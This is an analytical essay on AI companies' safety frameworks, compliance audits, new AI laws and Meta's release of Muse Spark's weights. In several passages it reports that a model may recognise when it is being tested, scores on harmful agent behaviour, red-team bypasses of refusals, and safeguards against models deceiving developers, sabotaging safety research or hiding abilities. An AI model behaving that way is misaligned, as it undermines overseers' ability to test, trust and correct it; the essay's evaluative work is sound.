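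Sceptics predicted that developers would loosen their rules as models neared the thresholds. Several revisions fit that prediction, and version 2.2 fits best. But version 2.0 loosened more than it tightened when Anthropic said its models were still below any harmful threshold. Some of that loosening seems to have come from the inconvenience of following detailed rules. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models improved so fast in 2025 that almost any date fell within a few months of some threshold.

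| Developer and text | Main changes | Direction | How close the developer was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Less frequent and less prescribed testing, a wider escape clause, new reports | Mostly looser | By its own account, no model had reached a harmful threshold |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Promise to define the next level's tests dropped, new thresholds added | Mixed | Seven weeks before it first applied ASL-3 |
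| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from protection against weight theft | Looser, and clearer | Eight days before it first applied ASL-3 |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Unilateral promise to pause removed, Risk Reports added | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Two weeks after it said that ruling out a threshold for AI research was getting harder |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Higher bar for automated AI research, more power for the trust | Mixed | Four to seven months before METR found nearly doubled progress with AI help |
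| OpenAI, April 2025 | Fewer risk levels, persuasion dropped, clause on rivals added | Clearer, and looser | Three months before it first treated a model as High in biology |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Security levels for each threshold, adoption may depend on other developers | Mixed | A few months before a model set off its early warning for cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold for manipulation, reviews of internal use | Mostly stricter | Weeks after a model may have set off its early warning for biological and chemical weapons |

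## What outside audits and new laws show about compliance

Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a safety framework, but it is harder to check whether the developer follows either one. Researchers have tried to do this by scoring companies' public documents against their promises. Since January 2026, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine in California.

### The White House commitments

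In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting unreleased weights from theft, but not withholding the weights of dangerous models.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They gave a point only where they found evidence in what the company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements.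 Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

The 16 companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13. Companies that made no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which raised the average.

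The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, against 45 per cent for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may reflect what a company was already doing. Similarly, a company that sells closed access may withhold its weights whether or not it has promised to.

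Companies did worst on protecting weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in their summary but 23 per cent in their tables, because Palantir gets zero in one place and full marks in the other. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security. But for each of the three questions on weights, at least one company had disclosed enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more. Meta's score matters for a promise to withhold weights because a company that usually publishes its models has little need to guard them for long. If one of those models proved too dangerous to publish, the company would have to protect the weights from theft for years.

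### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories had each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Publishing a document is much easier than withholding a valuable model, so the deadline was a mild test of whether companies would keep their promises.

When METR updated its list soon afterwards, ten of the original sixteen had published a framework, though xAI's was only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other four (Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published nothing that METR counted.

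Fewer of the developers of open-weight models had published a framework. Eight of the sixteen companies had released the weights of one of their main language models by then, and four of those (Cohere, G42, Meta and xAI) had published a framework, compared with six of the other eight. This count treats Google and Microsoft as closed because they released weights only for smaller models. With so few companies, a difference of two is too small to show that open release was the reason.

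The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, applied a stricter standard nine days after the deadline. It found that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not kept every part of the promise. It gave six an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

By December 2025, METR had added Nvidia, one of the four companies that joined the commitments late, to its list of companies with frameworks. Six signatories still had none. Five of them (01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) published open-weight models. These companies let the deadline pass without announcing that they were breaking a promise, like the companies that stopped reporting on their emissions targets.

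### Grading the frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, graded the twelve frameworks that existed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, including whether a company had stated the most risk it would accept and whether it had a senior executive responsible for risk. Firm promises earned more credit than phrases such as "we may consider".

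The median framework scored 18 per cent. Anthropic's scored highest at 34, followed by OpenAI's at 33, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8. The researchers also calculated that a company copying the best passage on each criterion from its rivals would score 54 per cent. They deliberately used the standards of industries with decades of practice, so low scores were to be expected. The gap between 18 and 54 is more informative, because at least one AI company had already made each of the promises needed to close it.

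All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, which gives them the room for interpretation that Karnofsky warned about in 2024.

The most recent ratings are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, told the press that companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But a panel of seven outside experts assigned the grades, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The table shows their grades for safety frameworks alongside the earlier results.

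| Developer | Weights it publishes | Framework soon after the Seoul deadline | Stelling and colleagues' score, 2025 | Panel's grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Yes | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Some smaller models | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Smaller models | Yes | 20% | C |
| Meta | Many models | Yes | 21% | C- |
| xAI | Older models | Draft | 16% | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Many models | No | No framework | D- |
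| Alibaba | Many models | Did not sign | No framework | D- |
| DeepSeek | Many models | Did not sign | No framework | F |
| Mistral | Many models | No | No framework | F |

The five companies that release their models most openly include the four with the lowest grades. The panel urged all four to publish a full framework, more than two years after Mistral and Zhipu promised one at Seoul. Several of the companies most likely to put a dangerous model's weights online therefore have no published threshold to test.

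The Future of Life Institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally near a danger threshold. Its reviewers thought this had undermined frameworks across the industry. They still graded these four companies' frameworks above all the others, because even a weakened framework contains more than none at all.

Scores like these are good evidence of whether a company has published a policy, how clear the policy is and how much the company discloses. They can also expose some broken promises, such as xAI's release of Grok 4 without the safety report that its framework had promised. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out.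 Sceptics predicted this kind of revision, although the thresholds had only ever been in a draft.

Scores are limited evidence of what a company will do when a model reaches its threshold. Stelling and colleagues graded whether a framework had a threshold, so a company could score well even if its threshold was far too high. They also couldn't tell a careful company that writes little from a careless one that writes well. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true, and it couldn't assess their spending on protecting weights because companies rarely disclose it.

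Alder's promise would probably rate well for clarity because it has a number, a baseline and a named decision-maker. But it would get the same rating whether Alder meant to keep the promise or planned to find fault with the trial. The real ratings have a similar weakness. Stelling and colleagues gave their highest score to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and within about three months Anthropic had replaced that version and removed the unilateral promise to pause.

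### What the laws require

The worked example suggested that Alder would keep its promise only if breaking it carried a large penalty and someone outside the company measured the threshold. Lawmakers have started to set penalties for companies that violate their own frameworks.

| Law | What a developer with a framework must do | Whether it may change the framework | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
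| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish the framework, follow it, and make no misleading claims about following it | Yes, if it publishes any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Yes, on similar terms | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
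| EU AI Act, through its code of practice | Give the framework to the EU's AI Office and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable | Yes, if it records how and why and sends the AI Office the new version | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Future of Life Institute lists a fourth law, Illinois' SB 315, alongside the California and New York laws as a baseline for what developers must do.

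None of the three laws in the table sets a danger threshold for weights. Each developer writes its own, and the California and New York laws require it to follow what it wrote. A company whose framework doesn't mention publishing weights doesn't break a promise by publishing them. SB 53 does require large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, a subject on which most companies scored zero in the White House study.

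The European code works differently because signing it is voluntary. Signing gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that refuse, as Meta did in July 2025, must show it some other way. The Act's safety duties apply even to openly released models if they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. However, the code's commitment to protect models from theft does not cover a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, so each strong open release reduces the number of models that companies have to guard.

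All three let developers amend their frameworks. This makes sense while testing methods are still changing, but it also lets a developer weaken a commitment instead of keeping it. Under SB 53, Alder's board could raise its threshold from twice the success rate to five times, release the model's weights the next day, and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change. In the worked example, Alder could loosen its rule in advance for $50 million because nobody was paying attention. Having to explain the change publicly would probably raise that cost, and a false explanation could break the law.

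A company can also separate its legal duties from its broader promises. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues graded the policy, which they considered more comprehensive than the framework. If only the compliance document counts as the framework under SB 53, Anthropic could break a promise in the policy without violating the part of the law that requires companies to follow their frameworks. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still apply.

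There is some evidence that the laws have prompted companies to write more. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the new texts sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### How much a fine changes

Withholding its dangerous model would cost Alder $2 billion, while reinterpreting the promise would cost $0.2 billion. A fine for reinterpreting it would have to exceed $1.8 billion to make withholding cheaper. At $1 million per violation, California would have to prove more than 1,800 violations. Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation, but a single release is unlikely to produce that many.

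The European maximum fine is more serious. A company with a worldwide turnover of $100 billion could be fined $3 billion, the figure used in the earlier table of Alder's choices. A fine that large would change Alder's decision if the chance of a penalty were above 60 per cent. A developer with a turnover of $5 billion would risk only $150 million, but it would probably also lose less by withholding.

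The American laws may do more by making bad decisions harder to hide. A lawsuit could force Alder to hand over the results of the trial it discarded, and SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers. If reinterpreting a promise became as embarrassing as openly breaking it, doing so would cost Alder $0.5 billion instead of $0.2 billion. Alder would still publish, but a company with less to gain from publishing might not. The prospect of being sued may also deter executives more than the fine alone would.

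### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over SB 53 began within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

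OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and the judgement of its internal safety advisers showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

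OpenAI told the public how it was reading the rule, which is less troubling than making a silent exception. But it clarified the rule in the same week the rule would have applied. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the text was unambiguous and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, since OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

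OpenAI therefore relied on tests it considered incomplete to conclude that the model lacked the ability, and then left out the safeguards. Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, this looks like the reinterpretation that sceptics expected. OpenAI could add safeguards later because GPT-5.3-Codex was a closed model, but a developer that interpreted its rule the same way before publishing weights could not.

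Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53. In February 2026 the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The outcome could affect how precisely companies write their frameworks. If a company can avoid a penalty by calling its own wording ambiguous, it has a reason to keep the wording ambiguous, and the low scores for stating acceptable risk suggest that most frameworks already leave room for this defence. Companies would have more reason to be exact if a court read unclear wording against the company that wrote it.

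States can also use older laws. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT deceptively while hiding its risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The case is about harm to users, including children, not danger thresholds. But a state could bring the same kind of claim against a company that advertised a safety promise it never meant to keep, even if no law on frameworks applied.

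### Who tests open-weight models

A penalty does little if the company alone decides whether a model has reached the threshold. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) noted that regulators don't let food and drug manufacturers judge the safety of their own products. They cited a survey in which AI experts rated thresholds for intolerable risk among the best ways to reduce the dangers of general-purpose AI. Some of the experts said the thresholds might work only if legitimate third parties identified them.

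In August 2026 the US government told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, in a Reuters report carried as The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). The report describes the leading Chinese open models as rivals to the best American systems, so the decision cannot be based on open models being too weak to need testing.

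The government may lose little by this when an open model is months behind closed models that the government has already tested, since the open model's abilities are probably familiar. But tests of a closed model don't show what people could do by fine-tuning a different one. A late finding also helps least after an open-weight release, because the developer can no longer restrict the model.

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office legal power to evaluate powerful models itself, and it lets the European Commission order a company to withdraw or recall one. Such an order would stop the company from distributing the weights but would not affect copies people had already downloaded. An American developer of open-weight models can hire a private evaluator before release, but the developer chooses the evaluator and, unless their contract says otherwise, decides whether to publish the results.

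## Meta's framework and the Muse models

Meta had more to lose than most companies from a promise to withhold weights because it had built its standing in AI by publishing them. In February 2025 it promised in writing not to release a model that reached a stated level of danger. In April 2026 it rewrote the promise and, in the same week, launched a model that it rated at that level before safeguards. It kept that model's weights private, but in October it published the weights of a later version.

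### The first framework

In June 2024, a month after signing the Seoul commitments, Meta released five research models and wrote in *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024) that "access to state-of-the-art AI creates opportunities for everyone". Some of the releases limited what people could do with a model once they had it. Researchers could download parts of Chameleon, a model that handles text and images together, but the licence allowed only research use.

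Meta (2025) first set out when it would keep a model back on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, in its *Frontier AI Framework*. It began with catastrophes it wanted to prevent, such as small groups with little training acquiring a known biological weapon. For each one it described threat scenarios, meaning chains of events that could bring it about. It then sorted models into three levels:

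- **Critical, "Stop development".** The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so that the scenario would not happen without that particular model, and Meta could not reduce the risk.
- **High, "Do not release".** The model would give significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling all of it.
- **Moderate, "Release".** The model would give no significant uplift.

Meta wrote that if a model rated high, "we will not release the frontier AI externally". Because Meta defined a full release as publishing the weights, this was a commitment to withhold weights, from a company that had something to lose by withholding them.

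The terms were weaker than the labels suggested. Meta had no numerical measure of uplift. It wrote that the science of evaluation was not yet good enough for one, and left the judgement to experts and senior managers. In its uplift studies, the comparison group could use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, so each strong model a rival published would make Meta's next one look less dangerous.

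The "uniquely enable" condition had a more serious version of the same weakness. Suppose two published models would help a novice make a pathogen equally well. Neither uniquely enables the attack, because the novice could use the other instead, even though the attack would fail if both developers had kept their weights private.

Meta's framework also let it move a model down from the critical level. If a model seemed to enable a scenario, Meta would pause and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. For instance, a model might guide somebody through growing a pathogen but not through spreading it. Meta could then add a spreading scenario to its framework, test again, and reassign the model to the high level. That is reasonable if the barrier is real, but it allowed Meta to respond to a crossed threshold by changing the framework.

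Meta stated in the same document that it intended to go on releasing models openly.

### The rewrite of April 2026

Meta announced the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April 2026 to replace its February 2025 framework, and presented it as more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The table compares the two texts.

| Term | February 2025 | April 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
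| Response at critical | "Stop development" until Meta finds adequate safeguards | "Develop with mitigations" | Looser |
| What makes a model critical | It uniquely enables a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk | The same, or further development alone could substantially contribute to a scenario | Stricter |
| Response at high | "Do not release"; reduce the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations" once the risk is moderate or lower | Clearer, and somewhat looser |
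| What makes a model high | Significant uplift | It could substantially contribute to a scenario | Probably stricter |
| Who may use a high-risk model's weights | A core research team | Whoever passes "heightened access controls" | Looser |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | These and loss of control | Stricter |
| What counts as a new danger | Harm that nobody could cause with existing tools | Harm that nobody could cause with existing tools other than general-purpose AI | Stricter |
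| Attackers considered before open release | Those using available tools to enhance the model | Those who retrain the model as well | Stricter |
| Models covered | Those beyond the most advanced models | Those beyond Meta's own, those matching a model it has already found dangerous, and any trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Stricter |

The change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" was smaller than it looks. In 2025 Meta already told its staff to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate, but didn't make clear whether they could then release it. In 2026 it made clear that they could. Like several of Anthropic's revisions, this settled an ambiguity in the company's favour, though many readers would have understood the old text to allow release.

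Meta gave up more at the critical level, where its old label required it to stop development and the new one lets it continue under certain conditions. In the table of thresholds, Meta allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". A page later, it says safeguards must first reduce the risk to moderate or lower. An executive who wanted to continue could cite the softer wording in the table.

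According to its change log, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the main standard for both the high and critical levels. That overstates the change at the high level, which decides whether most dangerous models can be published. In 2025, a model already rated high if it gave significant uplift, even if it wasn't the only source of help. The new wording covers any model that is "a material factor" in a scenario, which is probably a lower bar but isn't much more precise.

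Meta more clearly widened the scenarios themselves. In 2025, an automated cyberattack counted only if it broke into a fully patched company network with the best available protection. In 2026, the network needs only security typical of its kind, which far more networks have.

The change to what counts as a new danger matters most for open models. Under the 2025 wording, Meta could argue that a published rival had already made a harm possible, so its own model added nothing new. Now it has to compare the harm with a world without general-purpose AI. But Meta kept its old definition of an uplift study, in which the comparison group can still use "existing AI models". Such a study could show little uplift from a dangerous model, and Meta could give that result some weight in its rating.

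Meta's framework also closed the gap that the Seoul definition of "frontier AI" had left for trailing open models. It now covers any model that is probably as advanced as one Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards. Once one Muse model had rated high, the framework covered every equally capable successor, however far rivals had moved ahead. The rule on computing power alone would catch fewer models. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that Muse Spark reached the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model, with less than a tenth of the computing power.

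For open releases, Meta promised to judge its safeguards against attackers who can fine-tune the model. It also promised to fine-tune the model on the dangerous subjects itself, to find the most that an attacker could get out of it. OpenAI applies a similar test to open-weight models. A developer that applies this test honestly can't rely on refusals that a little fine-tuning removes.

In the passage where Meta said in 2025 that it intended to keep releasing models openly, it instead now mentions the benefits of sharing weights "consistent with the processes set out in this Framework".

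In the terms of the Alder example, Meta revised its promise just before the test. It dated the new text 7 April and launched Muse Spark the next day, so it had almost certainly seen most of the model's test results while drafting. Sceptics expected revisions at exactly this point, and expected them to loosen the promise. Meta did weaken what it promised to do about a critical model, but on paper it made publishing a dangerous model's weights harder.

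### What the tests of Muse Spark found

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division Meta built after reorganising its AI work in 2025. Meta gave its ratings in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. That delay is tolerable for a model on Meta's own servers, but in an open release, people would have downloaded the weights nearly three weeks before outsiders could read why Meta thought releasing them was safe.

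Meta rated Muse Spark high in chemistry and biology before safeguards because it was "unable to rule out the possibility" that a public deployment could materially contribute to its threat scenarios. It didn't claim to have shown that the model would help people make weapons. Karnofsky had recommended the same caution in 2024.

Some of the tests covered the steps that normally hold an attacker back. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed downloadable models.

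| Steps tested | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

At least one model already available to download did about as well as Muse Spark on two of the three sets, and better on biology. Under the 2025 definition of a new danger, Meta could have used this to argue that Muse Spark added little. Meta still rated Muse Spark high, which is some evidence that the stricter baseline had an effect.

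Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower" with safeguards in place. It had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect persistent misuse and monitor users' behaviour over long periods. On BioTIER, a set of requests that could support the development of biological weapons, Muse Spark refused or answered safely 98 per cent of the time, against 75.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 95.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

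Meta ran those refusal tests on the deployed system, which included protections on its own machines. Detection and monitoring also work only while Meta runs the model. Meta's rating of "moderate or lower" therefore applied to Muse Spark inside Meta AI, the company's assistant, and couldn't have applied to the same weights on someone else's computer.

In cybersecurity, Meta rated Muse Spark moderate or lower. The model solved 65.4 per cent of the challenges in Cybench, a standard test, on a single attempt, while Anthropic had reported 93 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 on a slightly smaller set. Under the April framework, a model stays at moderate if it solves fewer than 75 per cent of simple challenges in every category within ten attempts, and one that does better has to take harder tests. Muse Spark would probably have passed 75 per cent with ten attempts, so its rating seems to depend on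 the harder tests. It completed none of the ten longer attack scenarios in one of those tests.

Meta also rated the risk of loss of control as moderate or lower. It defines loss of control as people being unable to direct, contain or shut down an AI system, with no feasible way of regaining that ability. Its framework's example of acceptance criteria in this area is a score of at most 50 per cent on a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents. Muse Spark scored 47.7 per cent, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta published the limit on the day it launched Muse Spark. It may have chosen 50 for reasons unconnected with the model, but a company that sets a limit after testing can choose one that its model passes.

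The example limits for biology are also lenient. Meta requires safe answers to at least 80 per cent of ordinary BioTIER requests, and to 40 per cent when testers use typical tricks to get round the refusals. A model could give dangerous answers to 60 per cent of those requests and still pass, although Meta says it may ask for more where the danger is greater.

An outside red team, hired to attack Muse Spark, found a handful of ways past its refusals, and Meta fixed most of them before launch. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta investigated and found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities.

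### Safety or business

Under the April rules, Meta had good reason to keep Muse Spark's weights private. It had rated the model's risk as high before safeguards, and at least some of those safeguards depended on Meta's servers. To publish the weights, Meta would have needed to show that the remaining safeguards could survive retraining.

In October, shortly after Meta launched a closed model called Muse Wonder, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that Meta generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. He was describing a general practice, which is weaker than saying that Muse Spark's tests had ruled out open release, although the April results would have supported that claim.

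There is also a commercial explanation for the closed weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes Muse Spark as Meta's first AI model without open weights. Critics had alleged that Llama 4, its open predecessor, had been trained on benchmark answers, which Meta denied. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Wang, according to *Life After Llama*. CNN's *Meta just picked a side in a big debate* (2026) reports that in late 2025 Meta began to concentrate on a closed model to compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is right, Meta had chosen to close Muse Spark months before it had a finished model to test.

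The two explanations don't exclude each other, but the order of events limits what the case can show about promises. If Meta would have closed Muse Spark nine times out of ten without any promise, an observer who began with an even chance that the promise was binding should move only to about 53 per cent after seeing it kept. These figures are invented, but 90 per cent is plausible because keeping the promise was also Meta's business plan at the time.

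Meta also did not present the closure as permanent. On launch day, Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

### Muse Glimmer and the promise about the board

Four months later, commercial reasons favoured releasing weights instead. On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, which Fortune (2026) describes as a group of open models designed to run on a laptop. Meta developed it partly from Muse Spark and released it with 30 billion parameters (weights) under a permissive licence. Meta also said that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a more powerful model, and was aiming to do so in "the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

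Glimmer probably never triggered Meta's promise to withhold weights. Under the April framework, only minor modifications inherit the rating of the model they come from, and a much smaller model built partly from a larger one is hardly a minor modification. Glimmer may well fall outside Meta's definition of frontier AI altogether, unless its training used enough computing to qualify.

Meta had several reasons to return to open weights. Chinese developers were publishing strong, cheap models, and CNN noted that businesses may come to depend on a company whose open models they build on. Meta also had less to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic by giving models away because, as *Meta Sparks A Price War* explains, advertising revenue can pay for its AI work. AFP's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) said that loose American rules for open models would give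 Meta an advantage over both companies.

The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties, but Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover frontier models.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of more than 6,000 words that accompanied Glimmer, Zuckerberg called "balance of power" the foundation of safety and argued on principle that nobody should accept an extreme concentration of power as the only safe path. The essay also bears on how he might judge a dangerous model. According to InfoCom's *Ο Zuckerberg προειδοποιεί κατά της συγκέντρωσης ισχύος στην εποχή της AI* (2026), he thought policy on biological and chemical threats should focus on controlling the production and distribution of dangerous materials and on developing treatments faster. He also thought wide access to strong AI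 would help people find and repair weaknesses in their systems.

That last argument is stronger for software than for disease. A programmer who finds a flaw can often repair it within days, while a new vaccine takes months at best. Controls on materials are worth having anyway and would reduce the danger from an open model, but governments don't yet control everything a competent biologist would need. A chief executive who believes the right defence is outside the model also has less reason to withhold its weights.

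Under Meta's April framework, either Wang, who runs the effort to build the models, or the company's director of alignment and risk approves each deployment. Zuckerberg now plans to have Meta's board approve the safety criteria and decide whether each new model meets them, according to Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*. He urged other companies to do the same, writing that it was in nobody's interest, including his own, for one person to be solely responsible for such decisions.

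This would separate the people who gain most from a launch from those who approve it, which Meta's earlier texts did not do. But the directors oversee a company that profits from releasing models, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect them, and they would depend on Meta's staff for the test results. A board can refuse a release, but it isn't the outside evaluator that Alder needed in the worked example, and it can't fine anyone. Austin (2026), a former Meta vice president of civil rights, responded to the essay's optimism by wondering "which Mark Zuckerberg wrote it".

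### The weights of Muse Spark 1.2

Meta published the weights on 15 October 2026, a little over nine weeks after promising them. It renamed the model Muse Spark Open and announced it in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them at a time, and can run on two well-equipped desktop computers. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the model is Muse Spark 1.2 and describes the tools released with it for further training.

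That was slower than "the next few weeks" had suggested. If Meta spent the extra time on safety work, the delay counts slightly in favour of promises, because supporters expected some companies to postpone a release rather than cancel it. But the delay could equally have come from adapting the model to run on desktop computers.

In its safety case for publishing Muse Spark Open, Meta said that it had given the model extra safety training, because people can modify open-weight models and run them on their own, and that the model had passed release criteria derived from a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports both statements but gives no risk rating and doesn't mention whether the board voted. It also doesn't explain how this framework relates to the April one, which has a different name.

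Meta had rated the original Muse Spark high before safeguards, and version 1.2 is unlikely to have less knowledge of biology after two rounds of improvement. Under the April rules, version 1.2 inherited the high rating if the changes were minor, but if they were major, Meta had to assess it again and publish the result. The rules also call for a prompt update whenever a model moves from closed to open release. In either case, Meta could publish the weights only if the safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower against attackers who retrain the model.

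Extra safety training would have to provide nearly all of that protection, since Meta's monitoring runs only on its own machines. Muse Spark Open is far larger than Llama 2-Chat, so retraining it to stop refusing requests would cost more, but Meta released it with support for that kind of retraining. Better safety training may resist retraining for longer, but Meta would have to publish tests against determined attempts before outsiders could give that possibility much weight.

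By October the commercial cost of publishing the weights was modest, because the model was no longer Meta's best. Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, without telling Constantin's outlet whether it would open those weights, and had since launched Muse Wonder. The licence limits the loss further by letting developers build on the model without letting large cloud companies profit freely from it. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, any business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to the model.

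Withholding the weights, however, would have been a real sacrifice for Meta. In August it had publicly promised to release them, the same week its chief executive made openness the centre of the company's public argument, and developers were waiting. Wang expected open models to eventually dominate the industry and wanted the centre of that work to stay in the United States. This is much closer to a genuine test than the closing of the first Muse Spark, because this time the promise to withhold dangerous weights conflicted with the business plan.

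Which outcome it was depends on how Meta reached its decision, and four accounts fit what it has said.

| How Meta could have reached its decision | Outcome | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Its tests put version 1.2 below high even without safeguards | Never triggered | Scores from a retrained version 1.2 that fall short of April's results |
| It rated the model high, and the safety training survived retraining | Kept | Independent researchers trying to strip out the refusals and failing |
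| It changed its criteria between April and October | Revised before the test | The new framework, with a change log and dates |
| It kept its criteria but reasoned that comparable open models made the extra danger small | Reinterpreted | A published rationale that relies on rival models |

The first account is hard to reconcile with the April rating unless Meta removed dangerous material from the training data, but the safeguard it mentioned was additional training. The second would be a notable technical achievement, and anyone with enough computing power can now test it. The framework's new name makes a revision more likely, though a journalist or press officer may have used a different title for the same document. The last account would contradict the rule Meta wrote in April, which compares a model's dangers with a world without general-purpose AI. It would still tempt any company in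 Meta's position, because Meta's own tests that month had already found an open model about as capable in biology.

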